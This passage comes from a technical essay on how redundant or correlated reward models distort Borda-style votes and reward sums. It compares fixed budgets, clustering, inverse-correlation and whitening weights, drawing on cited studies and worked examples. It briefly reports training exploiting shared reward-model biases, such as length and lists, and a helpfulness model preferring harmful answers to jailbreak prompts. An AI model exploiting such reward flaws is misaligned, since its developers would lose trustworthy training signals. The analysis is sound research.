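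There is a standard correction for this noise. If two principles have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of 0.61 with a second run of itself, dividing 0.5 by 0.61 gives an estimated noise-free correlation of 0.82. The corrected figure is probably the better guide to a long training run, because random errors tend to cancel across prompts, while a shared value gets extra weight on every prompt.

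Agreement on pairs also overstates how often two models choose the same winner from a large batch. Eisenstein and colleagues found that two of their largest helpfulness models with different pretraining chose the same best response out of 16 only 44 per cent of the time. For models with the same pretraining, the figure was 55 per cent.

Averaging reward models also worked better when their pretraining differed. In a summarisation task, the system sampled 64 summaries and kept the one with the highest reward. According to a larger reward model, this summary beat one from the original system 85.3 per cent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with the average of five models with the same pretraining, and 90.0 per cent with the average of five with different pretraining.

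But even the more varied panels shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model for helpfulness against five reward models with different pretraining, about half of its answers came to contain lists, compared with about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length, and those from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Training against individual reward models produced the same patterns, so averaging could not correct them, and a vote would be unlikely to.

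As training on the summarisation task went on, the reward models' rankings became less alike overall, especially when their pretraining differed. But the models could disagree about most responses and still all reward length, so a low average correlation would not have revealed the problem.

Reward models for different principles may share even more errors than these panels did if a developer builds them from the same base model and the same judge's verdicts. Williams usually built them this way, and Kyrychenko and colleagues relied on one judge for all 185 principles. If that judge is biased towards longer responses, its verdicts will make longer responses seem better under every principle on the list.

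### What a correlation leaves open

The correlation between two reward models depends on the prompts and responses used to measure it. The correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 in *HelpSteer* to 0.50 in *HelpSteer2*. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger language models, whose responses were nearly all coherent, so coherence no longer distinguished good responses from bad ones.

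Reward models that agree on ordinary prompts may disagree on unusual ones. On the jailbreak prompts that Siththaranjan and colleagues used, the helpfulness model preferred the harmful answer far more often than the harmlessness model did. The gap means that the two disagreed on at least 48.7 per cent of those prompts, so their rank correlation there was at most about 0.03.

The harmlessness and toxicity models in the four-model case could differ in the same way. Both would give an insult a low score, but only the harmlessness model should give a low score to polite instructions for making a poison. If requests for such instructions make up 1 per cent of the prompts, and the models give opposite verdicts on all of them and agree on the rest, their correlation is 0.98 and the formula counts them as 1.01 voters. A developer who removed the harmlessness model as redundant would lose its low scores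 for these instructions, where it matters most.

Agreement may also come from prompts to which neither principle applies. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) tested principles from Anthropic's original work on training models with a constitution. In both of its datasets, each principle was either irrelevant or neutral between the two responses more than half the time. Williams told GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer only A or B, and Kyrychenko and colleagues also recorded a choice from Llama-3-8B every time. Where a principle gives no guidance, such a judge must choose on some other basis, perhaps general quality or length, and it may use the same basis for every principle. If it does, part of the measured overlap comes from these fallback choices. That part still affects a Borda vote, because a reward model ranks every batch whether or not its principle is relevant.

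Near-duplicate responses can make the overlap look too small. Suppose a batch of eight contains one excellent response, one terrible one and six near-copies, and suppose two reward models agree on the best and the worst but order the near-copies at random. Their average rank correlation is about 0.58, although they agree about every difference that matters. If both models instead slightly prefer longer sentences, the correlation could rise to 1 even though they agree no more about quality.

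A correlation also doesn't show why two models agree, because different reasons for agreement can produce the same correlation. The honesty and harmlessness models might both give a low score to a response that invents a drug dose, one because the dose is false and the other because it is dangerous. Two moral theories can likewise condemn the same lie on different grounds, and a developer may well want to count both. But if the harmlessness and toxicity models both penalize an insult because it is cruel, one value is counted twice. If both penalize a response because it is short, the agreement reflects a fault in the training data and shouldn't count at all.

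New tests can separate some of these explanations. Lengthening a response without changing its content would show whether two models share a length bias. Testing the honesty and harmlessness models on responses that are dangerous but true, or false but harmless, would show whether they score them differently when they should. Using a different judge with the same principles would help show how much of the agreement came from the first judge.

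### Effects on the result of a vote

Even with an exact measure of overlap, a developer would not know how often overlap changes the winner. The toxicity model reversed the result in the four-model case because x led z by 2 points and the new ranking favoured z by 4. If x had led by more than 4, the duplicate would not have changed the winner. None of the studies cited here compares the winners of a rank-based vote with and without a redundant reward model.

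The closest evidence comes from Clifford and colleagues. With two responses, their majority vote over principles is equivalent to a Borda vote. They compared a simple method of generating principles with a refined one that discards weak principles and rewrites mediocre ones. On the dataset whose clusters they show, the simple method produced one dominant cluster of similar principles, while the refined method produced a more varied set. Across all their tests, refinement raised the majority vote's accuracy at predicting human choices from 60.7 to 64.6 per cent. The accuracy of a language model that read all the principles rose only from 64.5 to 65.5 per cent.

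This is to be expected if repetition distorts a vote count more than it misleads a reader, who can ignore it. But refinement also made the principles more accurate and more widely applicable. Before counting any votes, Clifford and colleagues had also selected principles that corrected each other's mistakes, which already favoured a varied list. Their comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from removing repetition.

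Shen and colleagues tested sums of criteria. Their method splits broad criteria into narrower ones and stops after rejecting a set number of proposals as redundant or misaligned. When they raised this limit from 15 to 20, the accuracy of an equal-weight sum fell from 70.0 to 66.3 per cent, while the accuracy of a sum weighted to allow for correlation stayed near 73 per cent. They attribute the fall partly to noise from correlated criteria. However, the test had only 350 pairs of responses, so the fall amounts to about 13 pairs. Accuracy with equal weights had also moved up and down at lower limits.

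## Merging and decorrelating redundant voters

A redundant voter changes a Borda result by adding weight to a ranking that already had some, so every repair removes weight. A developer can decide which voters should lose weight by listing values in advance or by looking for overlap among the voters.

### A fixed budget for each value

The simplest fix is to give each value a fixed weight, regardless of how many models express it, and divide that weight among those models. In the four-model case, helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty each get a third of the vote. If avoiding toxicity is part of harmlessness, the harmlessness and toxicity models get a sixth each, and x wins, as it did before the fourth model was added. Adding ten more toxicity models with the same ranking would not change the result.

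*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark that grades AI agents on building financial spreadsheets, divides its score this way. The category for assumptions has 7.0 per cent of the total, split among seven criteria by importance. One of the most important criteria normally has 2.94 per cent, but this rises to 3.21 per cent on a task where another of the seven doesn't apply, and the category's total stays at 7.0. An eighth criterion on assumptions would likewise take its weight from the other seven, not from criteria in other categories.

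Credences already limit the total weight of redundant theories. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. If someone divides 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism equally among ten versions, they still hold 90 of 100 seats between them.

With reward models, the developer has to choose the list of values, and this choice can determine the winner even when the list contains no duplicates. If only the first three models vote, with a third of the weight each, x wins. But a developer might reasonably start with two equally weighted values, quality and safety, and split quality into helpfulness and honesty. Harmlessness then has half the weight and the other two have a quarter each. The totals become 0 for x, −0.5 for y and 0.5 for z, so z wins.

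People are also not very good at setting such weights. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* compared the weights that experts had given to rubric criteria with a panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. The average correlation was about 0.2, and it was negative in 10 of the 48 rubrics where the comparison was possible. But if every criterion gets an equal vote, several minor style criteria can together outweigh factual correctness, as *Not All Criteria Matter* points out.

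The main advantage of a budget is that voters' weights don't depend on how often they agree. If the honesty and harmlessness models both vote against an invented drug dose, each keeps its full weight because the developer listed them as separate values. Budgets also satisfy Updating Consistency (giving a voter more weight never makes the outcome worse by that voter's ranking), provided that the extra weight is taken proportionally from all the other voters.

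### Clustering by similarity

If there is no agreed list of values, a program can group the voters by similarity. It measures how similar each pair of voters is, puts pairs above a cut-off in the same group, and gives each group one vote. The cut-off therefore determines the number of votes.

Suppose an agent has equal credence in eight theories, which rank four options as follows.

| Theory | Ranking |
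|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | B, A, C, D |
| 3 | B, C, A, D |
| 4 | B, C, D, A |
| 5 | C, B, D, A |
| 6 | C, D, B, A |
| 7 | D, C, B, A |
| 8 | A, D, C, B |

Among the first seven theories, each ranking differs from the next by a single swap, so the two have a rank correlation of 0.8. The eighth has a correlation of at most 0.2 with any of the others. If the cut-off is 0.85, all eight theories vote separately. B and C then tie for first place, and A ties for last.

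If the cut-off is 0.75, a program that links every pair above it will put the first seven theories in one group. Theories 1 and 7 are exact opposites, but a chain of small differences connects them. If the group votes with its members' average Borda scores, the eighth theory has half the total weight, and its favourite, A, wins.

The program could instead require every pair within a group to exceed the cut-off. This breaks the chain, but the breaking points are arbitrary. At 0.75, no group can contain more than two of the first seven theories, so at least one of them is left unpaired and has twice the weight of a theory in a pair. Leaving the eighth theory aside, B beats C if theory 1 is the only one unpaired, and B ties with C if theory 7 is. Gustafsson and Torpman's criterion, which merges two theories only if the agent is certain never to face a case where they differ, amounts to the strictest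 possible cut-off. It can't form chains like this one, but it counts near-copies separately.

A program can also group criteria by meaning instead of by how they rank responses. Yang and colleagues do this in a training method that randomly drops criteria so that the language model can't exploit any one of them. Suppose three criteria repeat one requirement, as in the rubric on nursemaid's elbow. If the method drops each independently half the time, it drops all three only one time in eight, and otherwise a response can still earn a reward for meeting the requirement. Yang and colleagues therefore drop similar criteria as a block, which removes the requirement half the time. But when the block is kept, its three criteria still have three votes, so the method doesn't remove the double-counting.

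Grouping voters by the text of their principles is less likely to discard real agreement than grouping them by their rankings. Honesty and harmlessness are worded differently, so they stay separate no matter how often they reject the same response. But grouping by text misses reward models with different principles that share a bias towards long responses, because that bias shows up only in their rankings.

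### Merging before the vote

After grouping the voters, the program has to combine them, and the order of the steps matters. MacAskill and colleagues discovered this when they considered how to mix theories that share a scale with theories that only rank options. A natural procedure is to combine the theories that share a scale first, and then let the result vote as a single theory with their joint credence. They test it on this case:

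| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, which only ranks | 4/9 | First | Second | Third |
| T2 | 2/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| T3 | 3/9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

T2 and T3 share a scale, so their scores can be averaged by credence, which gives A 8, B 10 and C 12. The merged theory ranks C first and A last. It has 5/9 of the credence against T1's 4/9, so C wins. But T1 and T2, which together have 6/9 of the credence, both rank A first and C last. If all three theories vote separately, A wins with a Borda score of 2/3 to C's −2/3.

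Merging turns T2's support for A into support for C. The same thing happens when a US state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who won it, including the votes it has because of residents who backed the loser.

The procedure also violates Updating Consistency. If the agent has no credence in T2, and 4/7 and 3/7 in the other two, A wins. If T2 then gains credence while the other two keep their proportions, C wins once T2 has more than one-eighth, even though T2 ranks C last. A wins again only when T2 has more than three-tenths and so outweighs T3 within the merged theory.

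MacAskill and colleagues therefore prefer a single vote, but Tarsney pointed out that this can violate Updating Consistency too. In his example, T1 also has gap sizes and scores options A, B and C at 20, 10 and 0, but it shares no scale with T2. T2 scores them 20, 10 and 0 in one state of the world and 0, 10 and 20 in the other. The agent has 4/9 credence in T1, 2/9 in T2 together with the first state, and 3/9 in T2 together with the second. T2's expected scores are therefore 8, 10 and 12. Variance rescaling stretches these small gaps until they match T1's, and C wins. If the agent then rules out the first state, A wins, even though she has become less confident of a view on which A is best.

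MacAskill and colleagues reply that the problem doesn't strictly arise in their book, which assumes that agents know the facts. Their tentative solution is to average over moral theories and states of the world together, instead of first working out what each theory recommends under uncertainty about the facts. If T2's scores keep their original size, A gets 13.3, B 10 and C 6.7, so A wins both before and after the update. However, this method overrides any moral theory that has its own view of risk, such as one on which people should make the worst possible outcome as good as they can. MacAskill and colleagues accept this because they regard attitudes to uncertainty as a matter of rationality, and don't think their account has to accommodate doubts about what rationality requires.

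The single vote also requires Borda or another scoring rule, because other rules produce no scores to rescale and add. MacAskill and colleagues say that a rule electing Condorcet winners would have forced them to merge first. An agent who adopts ranked pairs to deal with duplicate options would therefore face this problem whenever some of her theories measure the gaps between options and others only rank them.

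Merging the members of a group does no harm when they rank the options identically, because they contribute the same Borda scores merged or apart. Even when they disagree, as T2 and T3 do, a program can average their Borda scores and multiply by their joint weight, which gives the sum they would have contributed separately. In the example, the merged theory's average Borda score for A is −0.4. Ranking the options again after averaging causes the harm, because it turns −0.4 into −2.

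### Weights from inverse correlations

Decorrelation adjusts the weights of individual voters without sorting them into groups. One version uses weights proportional to the inverse of the correlation matrix times a vector of ones:

**w** ∝ Σ⁻¹**1**

These weights are chosen so that, for each voter, multiplying every voter's weight by its correlation with that voter (1 for the voter itself) and adding the results gives 1. If two reward models have a correlation of 0.9 and a third is independent of both, the first two get about 0.53 each, because 0.53 + 0.9 × 0.53 ≈ 1, and the third gets 1. The two near-copies have about 1.05 votes between them. When several models all have the same correlation with each other and none with any other voter, their weights add up to their effective number.

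These weights are well justified if the models are noisy measurements of the same thing. If the models are also equally strong and equally noisy, the weights minimize the bound on mistakes that Shen, Qiu and colleagues proved. But that bound depends on the correlation between errors, which can't be determined from the scores alone. If honesty and harmlessness have a correlation of 0.5, they get two-thirds of a vote each, even if all their agreement comes from responses that are both false and dangerous.

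The method makes even less sense for rival moral theories. Tracy has 98 per cent credence in prioritarianism, divided among 98 versions, and 2 per cent in utilitarianism. If the 98 versions nearly always agreed with each other, and their rankings were uncorrelated with the utilitarian ones over many decisions, the versions would share about one vote and utilitarianism would get another. Utilitarianism would then count for about as much as prioritarianism, despite her much lower credence in it.

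### Negative weights

Inverse-correlation weights can also reverse a voter's ranking. Suppose a helpfulness model has a correlation of 0.7 with both an accuracy model and a clarity model, and those two have a correlation of 0.2 with each other. The weights are −0.91 for helpfulness and 1.36 for each of the others. Accuracy and clarity already cover most of what helpfulness measures, so the formula subtracts helpfulness to avoid overcounting what the three share. When two responses are equal on accuracy and clarity, the vote favours the one the helpfulness model ranks lower, even though the developer wanted helpful responses.

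A response can even lose to one that all three models rank lower. Suppose accuracy and clarity each rank response a directly above response b, and helpfulness ranks a four places above b. The first two models put a ahead by 2 × 2 × 1.36 = 5.45 points, but helpfulness has a negative weight and subtracts 8 × 0.91 = 7.27, so b finishes ahead.

If a model has correlation *a* with each of two others, and they have correlation *b* with each other, its weight is negative when *a* is greater than (1 + *b*)/2. In this example the limit is 0.6. A developer who measured *a* as 0.6 instead of 0.7 would give helpfulness no weight, and one who measured it as 0.5 would give it 0.29. A modest error in the correlations can therefore change whether a value gets positive, negative or zero weight.

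One remedy is to forbid negative weights. Inverse-correlation weights minimize the variance of the weighted total for a given sum of weights. If no weight can be below zero, the same minimization gives helpfulness a weight of 0 and the other two equal weights. The total still has a correlation of 0.90 with helpfulness, compared with 0.77 for each of the others, so dropping helpfulness does less harm than the zero weight suggests. But anything that only the helpfulness model detects no longer affects the total, which would be serious if the harmlessness model were the one with zero weight.

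Two milder methods keep the weight on helpfulness positive here. Whitening uses the inverse square root of the correlation matrix instead of the inverse. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, explain that it converts the rewards into uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one of the original rewards, and applies the developer's weights to them. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, use a discount that multiplies the spread of each criterion's scores by the sum of one minus its correlation with each of the others. The table assumes equal spreads and divides that sum by the number of other models. Only the ratios between weights within each example matter.

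| Method | Two models correlated at 0.9 | Independent third | Helpfulness | Accuracy and clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse correlation | 0.53 each | 1 | −0.91 | 1.36 each |
| Whitening | 0.73 each | 1 | 0.32 | 0.93 each |
| Discount | 0.55 each | 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 each |

Neither of the milder methods fully removes the extra influence of duplicates. Under whitening with equal weights, *n* near-exact copies of an otherwise independent model get about √*n* votes in total. In the four-model case, z wins once the harmlessness and toxicity models together have more than 1.5 votes. If the other values are uncorrelated over many prompts, whitening gives the pair 1.41 votes, so x still wins with one duplicate. A second duplicate raises the group's total to 1.73, and z wins.

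Under the discount, a model that enters twice alongside two unrelated models gets 40 per cent of the weight instead of the third it would get if it entered once, and its share approaches one half as the number of copies grows. *MatrixReward* also calculates the correlations separately for each batch. If a developer did this in the four-model case, the harmlessness and toxicity models' joint share would fall only from 50 to 47 per cent, and z would still win.

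### Whitening in training

Whitening can produce negative weights too, especially when the developer's own weights are unequal. Olaleye and colleagues prove that if two rewards have weights *a* and *b*, with *a* the larger, whitening reverses the second reward exactly when their correlation is greater than

2*ab* / (*a*² + *b*²)

For weights of 1 and 0.3, the limit is a correlation of 0.55. They tested this by training a small language model on school mathematics problems, with a weight of 1 for a correct answer and 0.3 for stating it in the requested format. The format reward counted only if the answer was correct, so early in training the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98. At that level the whitened weights are 2.94 and −2.01, which gives the highest reward to a correct answer in the wrong format. Over 500 training steps, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while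 accuracy kept rising. Whitening trained the model to give up the format reward, which the developer wanted even though it nearly duplicated the reward for correctness.

Olaleye and colleagues also compared whitening with GDPO on a second task, calling software tools. GDPO rescales each reward separately among the responses to each prompt before adding them. With three rewards, whitening produced a higher total training reward in all seven pairs of runs, by 3.8 per cent on average. On new prompts, its accuracy was 0.438 and GDPO's was 0.446, but the difference was not statistically significant. With four rewards, whitening's accuracy was about 0.03 lower than GDPO's. The whitened method also rescaled rewards over all the prompts in a training step instead of prompt by prompt, so the higher training reward may not be due to whitening. Olaleye and colleagues do not recommend the method for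 improving accuracy, and they advise developers to merge near-duplicate rewards or leave them unwhitened. They also suggest setting negative weights to zero but have not tested this.

They also find that their bound on the error in the whitened weights grows steeply as rewards become more redundant. The correction is therefore likely to be least reliable for highly redundant rewards, which is where a developer most needs it.

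In *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) report better results from whitening with equal weights. They used it in training LongCat-Flash, a language model from the Chinese company Meituan, because summing correlated rewards can count the same variation twice. In a trial on a smaller model, adding whitening to GDPO raised scores on five of seven benchmarks, left one unchanged and slightly lowered the other. The largest gain, from 78.6 to 81.3, was on a test of following instructions.

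This gain probably did not come from removing double-counting. The instruction-following, mathematics and code tasks each had only two rewards. When two rewards have equal weights and equal variances, whitening multiplies their total by 1/√(1 + ρ), where ρ is their correlation, so it can't change which response scores higher. It does change how strongly one task influences training compared with another, which might explain the gain. Only the writing task had three rewards, so only there could whitening have substantially changed their relative weights. At full scale, Bai and colleagues compared their complete method with GRPO and found large gains in writing and mixed results in reasoning and coding, but they did not test whitening separately.

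*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) shows that correlations between rewards can be useful in training without changing the voters' shares. The method adds up the rewards as usual, then divides the total by a number that rises with their correlations. When a seven-billion-parameter model was trained on code, the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks was 51.5 per cent with this method and 47.3 per cent with GRPO. Dividing every response's total by the same number doesn't change the order of the responses, so a duplicated reward still counts twice.

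Rescaling each reward separately doesn't help with duplicates either. GDPO does this to keep a reward with large values from dominating, and ranking has the same effect in a Borda count, but with both methods a reward that enters twice still has twice the influence.

### Weighting and removing rubric criteria

The results are more encouraging when the weights can be checked against a known answer, which a vote among values doesn't have. Shen, Qiu and colleagues had a language model remove rubric criteria that largely overlapped with others, then compared ways of weighting the rest. On a benchmark of 10,200 human choices between responses, whitened weights agreed with people 73.7 per cent of the time, compared with 71.2 per cent for equal weights and 72.6 per cent for weights chosen by a language model. Decorrelation has a clear purpose here because the criteria are all evidence about which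 response a person preferred, and counting the same evidence repeatedly can mislead.

*MatrixReward* comes closest to testing these weights in a Borda count. For each criterion, a judge compares every pair among eight responses. Each response's score is its share of wins, with ties counting as half, which is a rescaled Borda score. The method combines its discounted weights with importance weights that a language model assigned when it wrote the criteria. An eight-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks, compared with 60.2 using the importance weights alone and 61.5 using weights based on the spread of each criterion's scores but not on correlations. The improvement from 61.5 to 63.0 suggests that allowing for overlap helped, though the two methods also measure spread differently.

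However, the best version rewarded each response for being close to the best score on every criterion and far from the worst. A plain weighted sum, which is a weighted Borda count, averaged only 59.8 with the same weights. Another version, which adjusted the distances for correlation to give less weight to qualities that the criteria share, averaged 61.1. That adjustment probably removed some agreement about good responses.

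Removing whole criteria or principles carries the same risk. When Williams removed principles one at a time, starting with those of lowest fitted weight, the combined model became less accurate at predicting human choices, even though some principles were fairly strongly correlated. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) examined five criteria over 210 attempts at consulting tasks. Two criteria, data integrity and the correctness of the work, had a correlation of 0.74, and the five probably measured only two or three underlying qualities. Even so, each criterion added distinct information to the decision to accept or reject an attempt. Three mattered mainly because they could block attempts near the acceptance threshold, an effect that a correlation over all attempts doesn't show.

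A narrower fix removes only the agreement that comes from a known, unwanted cause. Suppose two reward models have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with response length. If the developer subtracts the part of each score that length predicts, the correlation between the remainders is (0.5 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or about 0.22, so length accounted for more than half of the original correlation. The subtraction also penalises responses that are long for a good reason, so it would suit a model for harmlessness better than one for detail.

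### Scores, ranks and batches

Weights designed for sums of scores may be wrong for sums of ranks. Suppose two reward models score eight responses. Both give one terrible response −10 and score the other seven between 0 and 1, in unrelated orders. The correlation between their scores is about 0.99, because the terrible response dominates the calculation, but the average correlation between their ranks is only 0.33. Inverse-correlation weights based on the scores give each model half a vote. A Borda count uses only the ranks, so each model should get three-quarters of a vote.

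Whitening the scores of two highly correlated models before ranking the responses adds a lot of noise to a Borda vote. If the models have a correlation of 0.98, each whitened component is roughly 3.9 times one model's standardised score minus 3.2 times the other's. These subtractions largely cancel when the components are added with equal weights. But if the responses are ranked on each component first, small differences between the models become differences of whole places. A developer using Borda should therefore calculate correlations from the ranks and apply the weights to the original rankings.

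Correlations calculated from many prompts are also safer to use than those from one batch. With eight responses, the rank correlation between two unrelated models has a standard deviation of 0.38, so many apparent overlaps will be accidental. Weights based on a single batch also depend on which responses it contains, including duplicates. Two models that agree about every difference that matters can have a rank correlation near 1 in one batch and about 0.58 in another that contains six near-copies. Inverse-correlation weights would then give the pair a total of about one vote in the first batch and 1.27 in the second, so correcting for redundant voters can make the result more sensitive to duplicate options.

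Fixed budgets don't have this side effect, but they don't protect against duplicate options either. The 60/40 case has only two rankings and nothing to merge, and B still wins when its inferior copy is on the list.
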